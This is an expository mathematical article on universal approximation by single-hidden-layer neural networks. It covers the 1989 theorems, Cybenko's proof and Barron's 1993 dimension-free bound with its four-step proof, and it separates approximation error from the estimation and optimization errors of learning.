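# Universal approximation by single-hidden-layer networks: Barron's bounds and what they say about learning

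## Single-hidden-layer networks and the three sources of their error

A single-hidden-layer neural network computes several weighted sums of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each, and takes a weighted sum of the results. *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) proved that, with enough terms, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a cube as closely as desired. *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) bounded the number of terms needed for one class of functions. Whether a network can learn these functions is a separate question.

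Approximation theorems show that good weights exist, but not that a network can learn them. Learning starts with a finite list of examples, and an algorithm has to get from those examples to the weights in a reasonable amount of time. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, points out that knowing some network can translate Chinese into English doesn't give us a good technique for constructing that network, or even for recognizing it. The book adds that networks do have powerful learning algorithms, which is true, but proving that good weights exist doesn't prove that those algorithms can find them in reasonable time, or that the examples contain enough information to identify them. Each of those claims needs its own argument.

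### The network and its parts

Barron writes a network with n units as

fₙ(x) = c₀ + Σₖ cₖ φ(aₖ · x + bₖ),

where the sum runs over k = 1, …, n. The input x is a list of d numbers. In the k-th term, aₖ is a list of d weights, and aₖ · x is the weighted sum: multiply each input by its weight and add. The bias bₖ shifts that sum. The activation function φ, the same in every term, turns the shifted sum into an output, and the output weight cₖ sets how much that output counts in the total. The constant c₀ moves the whole function up or down. Each φ(aₖ · x + bₖ) is a unit (many papers write node or neuron), and the n units together form the hidden layer, which sits between input and output.

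Most of the theory uses one of two kinds of activation function. Barron defines a sigmoid as any bounded function that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞, including smooth S-curves and abrupt steps. Some papers use limits of −1 and 1 instead, but the same networks can be written either way by adjusting c₀ and the cₖ. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise.

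Each unit has d input weights, a bias and an output weight, and c₀ is one further parameter, so the network has (d + 2)n + 1 parameters in total. A network with 10 inputs and 100 units has 1,201.

With a single input it is easy to watch the units at work. Make the weight a very large, and a smooth sigmoid becomes for practical purposes a step from 0 to 1 at the point x = −b/a, where the shifted sum changes sign. Neural Networks and Deep Learning builds a bump out of two such steps with output weights 0.8 and −0.8. Let both input weights be 1,000, the biases −400 and −600, and c₀ zero. The steps then fall at 0.4 and 0.6:

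| x | Unit with step at 0.4 | Unit with step at 0.6 | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |

Many bumps of different heights placed side by side form a staircase, which can closely approximate any continuous curve on an interval if its steps are narrow enough.

### The target, the examples and the squared error

The target, f, is the function that the network should match. The learner has only N training examples (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), each an input paired with a response. *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (Barron, 1994) assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and defines f(x) as the average response among cases whose input is x. The response may equal f(X) exactly, or it may be f(X) plus noise that averages to zero. It can also be a yes-or-no label coded as 1 or 0, in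 which case f(x) is the probability of a yes for input x. The distribution of the inputs alone is the input distribution, μ.

The squared error of a network g is the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over inputs x drawn from μ, so it depends on where the inputs fall. Suppose the target is the bump above and the network outputs 0 everywhere. If the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, a fifth of them land under the bump and the squared error is 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128. If only one input in a hundred lands there, the squared error is 0.0064, even though the network and the target are the same as before. A network can therefore have a small squared error and still miss badly at rare inputs. Cybenko's theorem is stricter because it guarantees closeness at every point of the cube.

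The squared error of g still measures how well it predicts when the data are noisy. The prediction error Y − g(X) is the sum of the noise, Y − f(X), and the difference f(X) − g(X). Squaring this sum and averaging gives the variance of the noise plus the squared error of g, because the noise averages to zero at every input and so the cross term vanishes. No network can reduce the noise variance, so the mean squared prediction error of g exceeds that of the best possible predictor by exactly the squared distance from g to the target f. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* to convert between the two quantities.

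The learner, however, can compute only the training error, the average of (Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ))² over the N training examples. This can be far lower than the error on new inputs. For example, a network could place an extremely narrow bump over each training input, with height equal to the response there, and output zero everywhere else. Its training error would be zero, but on new inputs it would do about as well as the lazy network.

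### Approximation, estimation and optimization error

Let R(g) be the average of (Y − g(X))² on a new example. Three networks matter besides the target: g\*, the n-unit network with the smallest R; ĝ, the n-unit network with the smallest training error, which statisticians call the empirical risk minimizer; and g̃, the network that the training algorithm actually returns. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the total error as

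R(g̃) − R(f) = [R(g\*) − R(f)] + [R(ĝ) − R(g\*)] + [R(g̃) − R(ĝ)]

and average each bracket over the random draw of the training set. The brackets are, from left to right, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error. The intermediate terms cancel, so the formula is true of any algorithm and any target. All the difficulty lies in bounding the pieces.

A staircase shows how they interact. Let the target be f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, with evenly spread inputs and noise of standard deviation 0.2 in the responses. Fix the edges of m equally wide steps in advance, so that only the heights remain to be learned. The best staircase takes the value of f at the middle of each step, and its squared error is 1/(12m²). The staircase that fits the data best takes the average response on each step. With 100 examples, equally many on each step, the expected errors are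 roughly these:

| Steps | Approximation error | Estimation error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0022 | 0.0055 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0041 | 0.0049 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.0080 | 0.0082 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 improves the best staircase but worsens the learned one, because each height is now the average of five noisy responses instead of ten. With a hundred times as much data, the learned staircase would improve too. The optimization error here is zero because the averages can be computed exactly. But if a program fitting the five-step staircase stopped early and left the last height at 0 instead of about 0.9, it would add about 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.16 to the error. That is roughly thirty times the other two errors combined, and more data would not reduce it.

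Real networks also adjust the positions of their steps, and then averaging parameters no longer helps. If the bump's two units are swapped, so that the step at 0.6 comes first in the parameter list, the network computes the same function. But averaging the original and swapped lists moves both steps to 0.5 and makes both output weights zero, which removes the bump. Because two perfect settings have a worse one halfway between them, the training error is not a convex, bowl-shaped function of the parameters, and an algorithm that moves downhill has no general guarantee of reaching the lowest point. Rödder, Hentschel and Engelke (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics*, describe exact minimization as usually infeasible for this reason.

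They also note that, oddly, the part of the error due to the algorithm is typically negative. Practitioners stop training early or penalize large weights, and the resulting network fits the examples worse than ĝ but predicts better. This is possible because ĝ is chosen for its fit to the examples, not for its predictions on new data. Jiao and colleagues instead define optimization error as the gap in training error, which cannot be negative because ĝ has the lowest training error by definition.

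Different theorems address each of the three errors. Universality theorems and Barron's bound concern the approximation error and ignore both the data and the training algorithm. Bounds on sample complexity, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy, concern the estimation error; Jiao and colleagues observe that such analyses often assume exact minimization, which makes the optimization error zero. Convergence proofs for training algorithms, and proofs that no fast algorithm exists, concern the optimization error. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) is organized around these three bodies of theory, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states their questions as which functions a network can represent efficiently, when training reaches useful solutions, and why the result holds up beyond the training sample. The first two kinds of theorem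 also count different quantities, which Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, distinguish as the number of parameters that a good approximation requires and the number of samples needed to determine one.

Which of these errors a claim about learning must cover depends on what "learn" means. In Leslie Valiant's definition, which Bottou and Bousquet take as their starting point, a problem is learnable when some polynomial-time algorithm probably finds an approximately correct answer. By that standard, even a good bound on the approximation and estimation errors is not enough to prove that a problem is learnable.

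### Waves, averages and rates

The Fourier transform rewrites a function as a recipe of waves, listing how much of each frequency to take and how far to shift each wave. The recipe for 3 cos 2x + cos 10x has two entries: amount 3 at frequency 2, and amount 1 at frequency 10. With several inputs a frequency is a vector ω, which points in the direction along which the wave varies and whose length |ω| measures how fast it oscillates. Barron represents the target as

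f(x) = ∫ exp(iω · x) f̂(ω) dω,

where exp(iω · x) is compact notation for a wave and the magnitude of f̂(ω) is its amount. Differentiating a function multiplies each amount by its frequency. In the example the slow wave contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the possible slope and the fast one 1 × 10 = 10, although the fast wave is a third the size. Totals of this kind, amount times frequency, are how Barron measures the oscillation of a target. A wave also has something in common with a unit: each depends on x only through a single weighted sum, ω · x in one case and a · x in the other.

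A convex combination is a weighted average whose weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, such as 0.5u + 0.3v + 0.2w. The terms can be functions as well as numbers. Averaging the outputs of two n-unit networks gives a network with 2n units that computes the average of their functions, which averaging their parameters generally does not do. A convex combination can also have infinitely many terms, in which case one can estimate it by drawing n terms at random, with the weights as probabilities, and taking their plain average. The expected squared error of this average is the variance of one draw divided by n.

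A squared error of order 1/n, where n is the number of hidden units, is at most a constant divided by n, so doubling n halves the bound. The typical size of the error is the square root of the squared error, so making its bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many units. (Papers that measure the unsquared error write the same rate as n^(−1/2).) At a rate of n^(−2/d), where d is the number of inputs, halving the bound on the squared error takes 2^(d/2) times as many units, which is twice as many for 2 inputs and 1,024 times as many for 20. But a rate doesn't specify the constant, and Barron warns that the constant in his own bound can be exponentially large in d.

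Polynomial growth is no faster than a fixed power of d, such as d³. In exponential growth, d is in the exponent, as in 2^d. At 10 inputs, d³ is 1,000 and 2^d is 1,024, but at 50 inputs, d³ is 125,000 and 2^d is about a million billion. Theorists usually treat polynomial running time as feasible and exponential time as infeasible. This rule is crude, because even d¹⁰⁰ counts as polynomial, but it is mostly adequate.

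### The curse of dimensionality

A grid with 10 points along each input axis has 10 points for one input, 100 for two, and 10^d for d inputs. A computer that visits a billion points per second finishes the grid for 10 inputs in ten seconds, but needs about 3,000 years for 20 inputs. A small grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so its grid would have 10^784 points.

Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality, and it can arise in three ways. A network that uses a separate bump for each grid point needs exponentially many units. A learner that must see an example near each grid point needs exponentially many examples. An algorithm that looks for good weights by trying 10 values of every parameter must search a grid in parameter space, which has far more dimensions than the input space. Even a network with one input and 10 units has 31 parameters, so the algorithm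 would have to try 10³¹ settings.

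## 1989 to 1993: one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, can represent only a narrow class of functions. By the late 1980s networks with hidden layers were doing well on many tasks, but nobody knew whether they had a similar limit. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, asked whether the successes reflected some deep capability or were "merely flukes". Three papers published that year settled what a single hidden layer can represent.

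An older theorem had seemed to settle it already. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov proved that every continuous function on a d-dimensional cube has an exact formula made only of addition and continuous functions of one variable:

f(x) = Σ_q g_q( Σ_p ψ_qp(x_p) ),

where q runs from 0 to 2d and p from 1 to d. The inner functions ψ_qp are the same for every target, while the outer functions g_q depend on f. Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out in 1987 that the formula has the shape of a network with a fixed number of units. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, objected that the functions inside it are not a given sigmoid. In practice, as Hornik and colleagues observed, people do the opposite of what Kolmogorov did: they fix the activation function without regard to the target and add units until the fit is good enough.

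A network with a fixed activation function cannot represent every continuous function exactly. For example, a network of logistic sigmoids, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), computes a smooth function, so it can approximate a function with a corner, such as |x|, but never equal it. The 1989 theorems therefore have this form: for every continuous f on a closed, bounded set K and every ε > 0, there are a number of units n and weights for which the network's output fₙ satisfies |f(x) − fₙ(x)| < ε at every x in K. In mathematical terms, the networks are dense in the continuous functions on K. The three papers differ in the activation functions they allow and in their proofs.

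| Paper | Activation function | Method of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Funahashi | Continuous, bounded, increasing | Write f as an integral over infinitely many units, then replace the integral with a finite sum |
| Cybenko | Any continuous sigmoid, increasing or not | Contradiction |
| Hornik and colleagues | Any nondecreasing function from 0 to 1, jumps allowed | Approximate f with cosines, then the cosines with units |

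All three papers also go beyond continuous targets. Funahashi shows that even when the target has jumps, some network makes the mean squared error as small as desired for inputs distributed uniformly over K. Hornik and colleagues show that for practically any function and any input distribution, some network is within ε of the function except on a set of inputs with total probability below ε. Cybenko treats classification, where the target jumps from one class label to another. A continuous network must be wrong somewhere near the jump, but the volume of the misclassified region can be made arbitrarily small.

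### A staircase with eight units

For functions of one input, a short proof gives the weights. *Universal Approximation*, a set of course notes by Sutherland (2025), presents it for a target on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds M. The network has a step unit every ε/M along the interval, and each unit's output weight is the change in the target since the previous step. The output therefore equals the target at every step. Between steps the target changes by at most M × ε/M = ε, so the error never exceeds ε. The network uses M/ε units, rounded up.

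Take f(x) = 4x(1 − x), a hump that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back. Its steepest slope is 4, so an error of at most 0.5 needs 8 units:

| Unit switches on at | Target there | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.3125 |
| 0.375 | 0.9375 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 0.625 | 0.9375 | −0.0625 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.1875 |
| 0.875 | 0.4375 | −0.3125 |

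At x = 0.3, the first three units are on and the output is 0.75, against a target of 0.84. The largest error, 0.4375, occurs at the right-hand end. Reducing the largest error to 0.01 takes 400 units, or about 200 if one adds a unit only when the target has moved by 0.01, as Sutherland suggests. Steep logistic sigmoids can replace the steps. At most one of them is partway up at any x, so this adds at most roughly another ε to the error.

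The construction fails with two inputs because a unit switches on along a whole line. The difference of two parallel units is a ridge across the entire square, and no simple pair of units makes a bump at one spot. Using waves avoids this problem. A sum of finitely many waves cos(ω · x + b) can approximate any continuous function on a cube, and each wave depends only on the single number ω · x, so a staircase of units can approximate it. Five waves at 400 units each make a network of 2,000 units. This method first breaks the target into functions of one weighted sum, then approximates each of those with units. The first step seems to be the harder one, according to Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*.

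### Cybenko's proof

Cybenko argues by contradiction, and the idea is easiest to see in a case where universality fails. Let the activation function be φ(t) = t, with one input, so that every unit is a straight line ax + b. Put a weight of +1 on the point 0, −2 on the point ½ and +1 on the point 1, and take the weighted total of a unit's values there:

b − 2(a/2 + b) + (a + b) = 0.

The total is zero for every unit, so it is also zero for a network of any size. For x² it is 0 − ½ + 1 = ½. The absolute values of the three weights add up to 4, so a network within ε of x² everywhere would have a total within 4ε of ½. Since the network's total is 0, ε must be at least 1/8, however many units it has.

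A signed measure generalizes the three weights by spreading positive and negative weight over the cube in any way, as long as the total size is finite. A measure annihilates a function if the weighted total, now an integral, is zero. Cybenko shows that if the networks are not universal, some nonzero measure annihilates every unit, and that no such measure exists for sigmoid units.

1. Suppose some continuous function f stays at least a fixed distance from every network. Sums and multiples of networks are again networks, so together they form a linear subspace, like a plane through the origin in ordinary space, and f lies off it.
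2. In ordinary space there is a direction perpendicular to the plane. The Hahn–Banach theorem supplies the counterpart for functions: a continuous linear rule L that assigns a number to each continuous function, with L(g) = 0 for every network g and L(f) ≠ 0.
3. By the Riesz representation theorem, every such rule is integration against a signed measure, L(h) = ∫ h dν. So ν is not zero, and yet ∫ φ(a · x + b) dν(x) = 0 for all weights a and biases b.
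4. Now use the sigmoid. The function φ(λ(a · x + b) + c) is also a unit, so ν annihilates it too. As λ grows, this unit tends to 1 where a · x + b > 0, to 0 where a · x + b < 0, and stays at φ(c) on the boundary between them. In the limit, ν(half-space) + φ(c) ν(boundary) = 0 for every c. Let c go to −∞, so that φ(c) goes to 0, and the half-space has measure zero. Let c go to +∞, and so does the boundary.
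5. Every half-space therefore has measure zero. Because positive and negative weight can cancel, this does not yet make ν zero. But a slab between two parallel boundaries is the difference of two half-spaces, so it has measure zero as well, and thin slabs can build up any reasonable function of a · x, including cos(a · x) and sin(a · x). Hence ∫ exp(ia · x) dν(x) = 0 for every a. This integral is the Fourier transform of ν, and only the zero measure has a Fourier transform that vanishes everywhere, which contradicts step 3.

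The argument is short and covers any number of inputs. It proves that some network approximates the target well by assuming that none does and deriving a contradiction, so it doesn't give the weights for any particular target.

### Which activation functions work

Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, used Cybenko's strategy to show that any continuous, bounded, nonconstant activation function is enough for universal approximation. This result did not cover unbounded functions such as the ReLU. Leshno and colleagues then considered any activation function φ that is bounded on every finite interval and continuous except on a negligible set of points. They proved that networks with activation φ can approximate every continuous function on every closed, bounded set if and only if φ is not a polynomial.

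One half is immediate. If φ is a polynomial of degree k, every unit is a polynomial of degree at most k in the inputs, and so is any sum of units, no matter how many there are.

For the other half, suppose first that φ is smooth and has one input. The expression

[φ((w + h)x + b) − φ(wx + b)] / h

is a network with two units, and as h shrinks it tends to the derivative with respect to w, which is xφ′(wx + b). Repeating this k times and setting w = 0 gives xᵏ times φ⁽ᵏ⁾(b), the k-th derivative of φ at b. Since φ is not a polynomial, each of its derivatives is nonzero at some b, so networks can approximate every power of x and therefore every polynomial. Karl Weierstrass had proved in the nineteenth century that polynomials can approximate every continuous function on an interval. Leshno and colleagues treat an activation function with corners or jumps by first averaging shifted copies of it,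 which smooths it, and they pass from one input to many by way of functions of one weighted sum, as in the wave construction.

The biases are necessary. Without them, units with φ = sin compute only functions of the form sin(a · x). These change sign when x does, so no sum of them can closely approximate cos x on the interval from −1 to 1. Adding a bias of π/2 turns the sine into a cosine.

### What the theorem leaves out

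The theorem puts no limit on the number of units. Cybenko wrote that he had "focused only on existence" and suspected that most approximation problems would need astronomical numbers of terms. The number of units also means little without some restriction on φ, because, as Leshno and colleagues note, a single unit with a certain continuous activation function can approximate any continuous function on any interval. Such an activation function can contain scaled-down copies of enough curves to approximate any continuous function, laid end to end along the line, and the bias determines which copy is used.

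The weights can also be any size. The derivative trick approximates x² on the interval from −1 to 1 with two logistic units, whose input weights are h and −h and whose biases are both 1. At h = 0.1, the largest error is about 0.001 and each output weight is about −1,100. At h = 0.01, the error is a hundred times smaller, but the output weights are about −110,000. The network computes x² as a small difference between very large numbers, so a slight error in a unit's output would ruin the approximation.

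The theorem doesn't involve data either. Hornik and colleagues prove that N units can exactly match any N examples with distinct inputs, but this holds even when the responses are random numbers, so an exact fit is no evidence of how well the network will do on new inputs. The staircase comes with a recipe for its weights, but the recipe needs the target's value at every step, and a learner has only the examples it happens to get.

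Many other families are universal in the same sense. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides list Fourier series, polynomials and Python programs, with the comment that people usually don't do machine learning with them. A lookup table that divides the cube into small enough cells and stores one value for each is also universal. But with 10 cells per axis and 20 inputs, a million examples fill at most one cell in a hundred trillion.

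A single-hidden-layer network can act as a lookup table. Suppose each of the d inputs is +1 or −1, and a step unit has bias −d and weights a, also a list of +1s and −1s. The sum a · x reaches d only when the input x equals a, so the unit turns on for exactly one input pattern, and its output weight stores the function's value for that pattern. With one unit per pattern, the network can represent any function of the d inputs, but it needs 2^d units, about a billion for 30 inputs.

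### Smoothness and the number of units

The number of units needed to approximate an ordinary smooth target depends on how many derivatives the target has. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017) state the result for smooth, nonpolynomial activation functions in *Why and When Can Deep*. If the partial derivatives of f up to order r are continuous and bounded, then on the order of ε^(−d/r) units achieve an error of ε at every point of the cube. With n units, the error therefore falls as n^(−r/d), and the squared error falls as n^(−2r/d), which is n^(−2/d) for a target with only one derivative.

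The rate comes from approximating the function with polynomials. On the order of q^d units can reproduce every polynomial of degree below q in d inputs, and the best such polynomial approximates a function with r derivatives with an error of about q^(−r). Setting n = q^d gives an error of n^(−r/d). Leaving constants aside, an error of 0.1 for a target with two derivatives takes 10 units with 2 inputs, 100,000 with 10 inputs and ten billion with 20. Extra smoothness reduces the number of units needed, but r has to grow in proportion to d to keep that number low.

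Poggio and colleagues call this rate the best possible among all reasonable methods, which roughly means those whose parameters change continuously as the target changes. The activation function with a built-in library of functions is not a counterexample, because a slight change in the target can change the bias by a large amount. In *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), Ronald DeVore, Boris Hanin and Guergana Petrova say that the flexibility of networks makes the choice of parameters less stable, and they list matching upper and lower bounds for ReLU networks on standard function classes as an open problem.

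So Cybenko's suspicion was right when all we know about the target is that it has r derivatives. But this is a worst-case result, and particular targets can be far easier to approximate. For functions in Barron's class, which is defined by a Fourier condition, the squared error is of order 1/n in any dimension.

### From "universal" to "can learn anything"

Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that "any lack of success in applications must arise from inadequate learning", too few units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. This list is nearly complete, but "inadequate learning" covers both too little data and an algorithm that fails to find good weights, which together account for most of what can go wrong. They also held that the successes of networks were not due to chance but reflected universal approximation. This conclusion is weaker. Polynomials are also universal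 approximators but have not had the same success, so universality cannot explain why networks succeed. The theorem does rule out the perceptron's problem, where the right function is missing from the class and collecting more examples cannot help.

Hornik went further in the 1991 paper, writing in the abstract that continuous mappings "can be learned uniformly" and in the introduction that the layered architecture has the potential to make networks "universal learning machines". The paper's theorems are only about approximation. Hornik is more careful in the closing remarks, warning that activation functions may perform differently in specific learning problems. Leshno and colleagues, by contrast, say outright that their paper does not concern learning.

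Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville write in their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) that a large network will be able to represent the target function, but that training may still fail to learn it, because the algorithm may not find the right parameters or may produce the wrong function through overfitting. 1Cademy's *Potential Flaws with Universal Approximation Theorem* reproduces the passage. Towards Data Science's *Can neural networks solve any problem?* quotes the book's caveat that a network may fail to learn, but still concludes that a neural network can in theory solve any problem.

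Hutter makes the inference more carefully in the tutorial *Universality of Neural Networks*, arguing that a network must be able to approximate a function to learn it, and that the two abilities coincide when an algorithm finds the global minimum. The first claim is right, at least if learning means reaching any desired accuracy. The second holds only if this is the global minimum of the true error, not the training error.

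Universality means that no number of examples fixed in advance can guarantee accurate learning for every target and every input distribution. Suppose the input distribution picks evenly among 2N points in the cube, and each point is labeled 0 or 1 by a coin toss. Some network fits all 2N labels. But a learner with N examples has seen at most half of the points and can only guess the labels of the others, so on average it gets at least a quarter of all the points wrong. This is true for every N, even with unlimited computing time. Sutherland states the general result that no algorithm can learn a universal class of yes-or-no classifiers in Valiant's sense, which requires such a guarantee.

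Learning is still possible with a class of networks that grows. Hornik and colleagues proposed the method of sieves, which lets the number of units increase slowly with the number of examples, and cited work by White showing that the resulting estimates converge to the target. This does not contradict the coin-tossing argument, because the estimates can converge for each fixed target even if no single N is enough for all targets. White's estimates are best-fitting networks, and finding those is a separate problem that theorists have proved hard even for very small networks.

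Even with a perfect training algorithm, we can guarantee a given accuracy from a given number of examples only if we assume more about the target function than continuity. Universality therefore does not imply that a network can learn every target function.

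## 1991 to 1993: Barron's bound on the number of units, and its proof

In June 1991 in Budapest, Barron, a statistician then at the University of Illinois, presented a bound on the number of units. He published the full paper in May 1993. He assumed that the target's Fourier transform has little weight at high frequencies, rather than that the target has a certain number of derivatives. Under that assumption, a network with n units can achieve a squared error of order 1/n, and this rate is the same for 2 inputs as for 2,000.

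### The Barron constant

The Barron constant of a target f is

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

the total over all frequencies of the amount of each wave times the length of its frequency vector. The functions whose constant is at most C form the Barron class. For a finite sum of waves the integral becomes a sum, which is 6 + 10 = 16 for 3 cos 2x + cos 10x.

C_f limits how steep the target can be. The waves that make up the gradient have amplitudes |ω| |f̂(ω)|, so their sum never exceeds C_f in magnitude, and a finite C_f guarantees a bounded gradient. The example reaches this limit at x = π/4, where both waves fall at their steepest and the slope is −16. Usually the waves are steepest in different places, so C_f is larger than the target's steepest slope. C_f can even be infinite when the gradient is bounded.

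The inputs lie in a ball of radius r around the origin, so the target's behavior outside the ball doesn't matter. The function f(x) = x, for example, has no suitable Fourier representation on the whole line, because it grows without bound. But Barron constructs functions that equal x between −r and r and then level off, and the more gradually they level off, the closer their constants come to 1. The bound holds for any such extension, and a smaller constant gives a better bound.

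### The theorem

For every target f with finite C_f, every input distribution μ on the ball, every sigmoid φ and every n ≥ 1, there is a network fₙ with n units for which

∫ (f(x) − fₙ(x))² μ(dx) ≤ (2rC_f)² / n.

The network can have c₀ = f(0) and output weights with |c₁| + … + |cₙ| ≤ 2rC_f.

The left side is the squared error. On the right, only the product rC_f depends on the problem. Measuring the inputs in millimetres instead of metres multiplies r by 1,000 and divides C_f by 1,000, so the bound doesn't change.

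The network may depend on f, μ and n, but the bound is the same for every μ. For example, μ can put probability 1/N on each of N training inputs. So for any N inputs in the ball with noiseless responses, some network with n units has a training error of at most (2rC_f)²/n. The absolute values of its output weights add up to at most 2rC_f, however small the error, whereas the two-unit approximation of x² from the universality proof needed output weights of about −110,000.

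The theorem covers more activation functions than its wording suggests. *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (2017) points out that the theorem also applies to the hyperbolic tangent after rescaling, and to the ReLU with twice as many units. The number of units doubles because subtracting a ReLU shifted by 1 from an unshifted ReLU gives a ramp from 0 to 1, which is a sigmoid.

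The proof turns the target into an average of infinitely many units and then draws n of them at random.

### Step 1: from the target to waves

Write f̂(ω) as its magnitude |f̂(ω)| times exp(iθ(ω)), where the phase θ(ω) is the shift of the wave. Because f is real, the imaginary parts cancel and only cosines remain. Subtracting the value at zero gives

f(x) − f(0) = ∫ [cos(ω · x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)] |f̂(ω)| dω.

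This is a weighted sum of waves but not yet an average, because the weights |f̂(ω)| need not add up to 1. Their total may even be infinite. Barron therefore multiplies and divides by |ω|. Let Λ be the probability distribution on frequencies with density |ω| |f̂(ω)| / C_f, which integrates to 1 by the definition of C_f. Then f(x) − f(0) is the average, over frequencies ω drawn from Λ, of

g_ω(x) = (C_f / |ω|) [cos(ω · x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)].

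A cosine never changes by more than its argument does, so |g_ω(x)| is at most C_f |ω · x| / |ω|, which is at most rC_f on the ball. Subtracting cos θ(ω) is necessary because dividing by |ω| would otherwise make the waves with small |ω| very large.

### Step 2: from waves to steps

Each g_ω depends on x only through z = ω · x / |ω|, the position of x along the direction of ω, which lies between −r and r. As a function of z, g_ω is 0 at z = 0 and has slope −C_f sin(|ω|z + θ(ω)). The slope is never steeper than C_f, whatever the frequency, because the wave's amplitude is inversely proportional to its frequency.

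With one variable left, a staircase can build the wave. If its steps become infinitely narrow, the step at position t gets the weight g′(t) dt, and the staircase equals the wave exactly:

g(z) = ∫ g′(t) step(z − t) dt for z ≥ 0,

where t runs from 0 to r and step(u) is 1 for u ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. For negative z, mirror-image steps that turn on as z falls below −t do the same job. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* derives the identity in this exact form from the fundamental theorem of calculus, while Barron uses finite staircases and lets their steps shrink.

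The absolute values of the weights add up to the integral of |g′(t)| from −r to r. Since |g′(t)| is at most C_f and the interval has length 2r, the sum is at most 2rC_f. The constant in the theorem comes from this bound.

Steps 1 and 2 together make f(x) − f(0) an average of random steps. Each random step has a frequency ω, which fixes its direction, and a position t between −r and r. Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, write out the distribution. In the notation used here, the density of the pair is proportional to

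|ω| |f̂(ω)| |sin(|ω|t + θ(ω))|,

so steps are likeliest where a strong, fast wave is steep. Let v be the integral of this expression over all ω and t. Every step then has height v or −v, and since the sine is never larger than 1, v is at most 2rC_f.

For f(x) = cos πx, with one input spread evenly between −1 and 1, the only frequency is π, so C_f = π. The function falls from 1 to −1 on each side of zero, so its total change is v = 4, below the upper limit 2rC_f ≈ 6.28. We draw a random step by tossing a coin for the side and choosing the step's distance t from zero with density (π/2) sin πt. The step has height −4 and is on at x with probability (1 − cos πx)/4, so its average value there is cos πx − 1 = f(x) − f(0).

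### Step 3: from steps to sigmoids

A step is a sigmoid by Barron's definition, so this part of the proof is unnecessary for step units. For any other sigmoid φ, the unit φ(λ(a · x − t)) tends to step(a · x − t) as λ grows, at every x not on the boundary a · x = t. The difference between the two is bounded and tends to zero almost everywhere, so its average square also tends to zero.

The boundary can be a problem if μ puts positive probability on it, as a distribution on training inputs may. For each direction, at most countably many positions t give the boundary positive probability, so the staircases can avoid them. Barron credits Eduardo Sontag with noticing that the proof needs this restriction.

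Approximating a step with a steep sigmoid works for the average squared error but not for the largest error. A continuous sigmoid must pass through ½, so near the jump it differs from the step by about ½, no matter how steep it is. Barron published an extension to the largest error in 1992, but Caragea and colleagues could not verify its passage from steps to general sigmoids. For ReLU units, they proved by a different argument that the largest error is at most of order √(d/n) for targets with a fixed constant. The gap does not affect the 1993 theorem, which concerns squared error.

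### Step 4: n random draws

Draw n steps independently from the distribution in step 2 and take the plain average of their values. This average is a network in which every output weight is v/n or −v/n. Fix an input x, and let U₁, …, Uₙ be the values of the n random steps there. Each has mean f(x) − f(0). The expected squared error at x is

E[((U₁ + … + Uₙ)/n − (f(x) − f(0)))²] = Var(U₁)/n.

Expanding the square gives n variances, plus cross terms that average to zero because the draws are independent. Dividing by n² leaves the variance of a single U, divided by n. Each U is 0, v or −v, so its variance is at most v², and the expected squared error at x is at most v²/n. This bound holds at every x, so it also holds on average over μ.

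The expected squared error of a random network is therefore at most v²/n, which is at most (2rC_f)²/n. At least one draw must be no worse than the average, so some network has a squared error this small. Replacing its steps with sigmoids of finite steepness adds a little error. But the variance of U is the average of U² minus the square of U's mean, so the expected error is strictly below v²/n unless f is constant on practically all inputs. This gap leaves enough room for the added error, which completes the proof.

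The dimension does not appear in the bound because the variance of an average depends on the size of its terms, not on how many inputs each term has. Petersen and Zech relate the argument to a theorem of Carathéodory, which says that in a space of m dimensions, any convex combination of points is also a convex combination of at most m + 1 of them. A space of functions has infinitely many dimensions, so the theorem gives no finite limit there, but an approximate version still holds. If no point is farther than b from the origin, any convex combination of the points is within a squared distance of b²/n of a plain average of n of them, repeats allowed.

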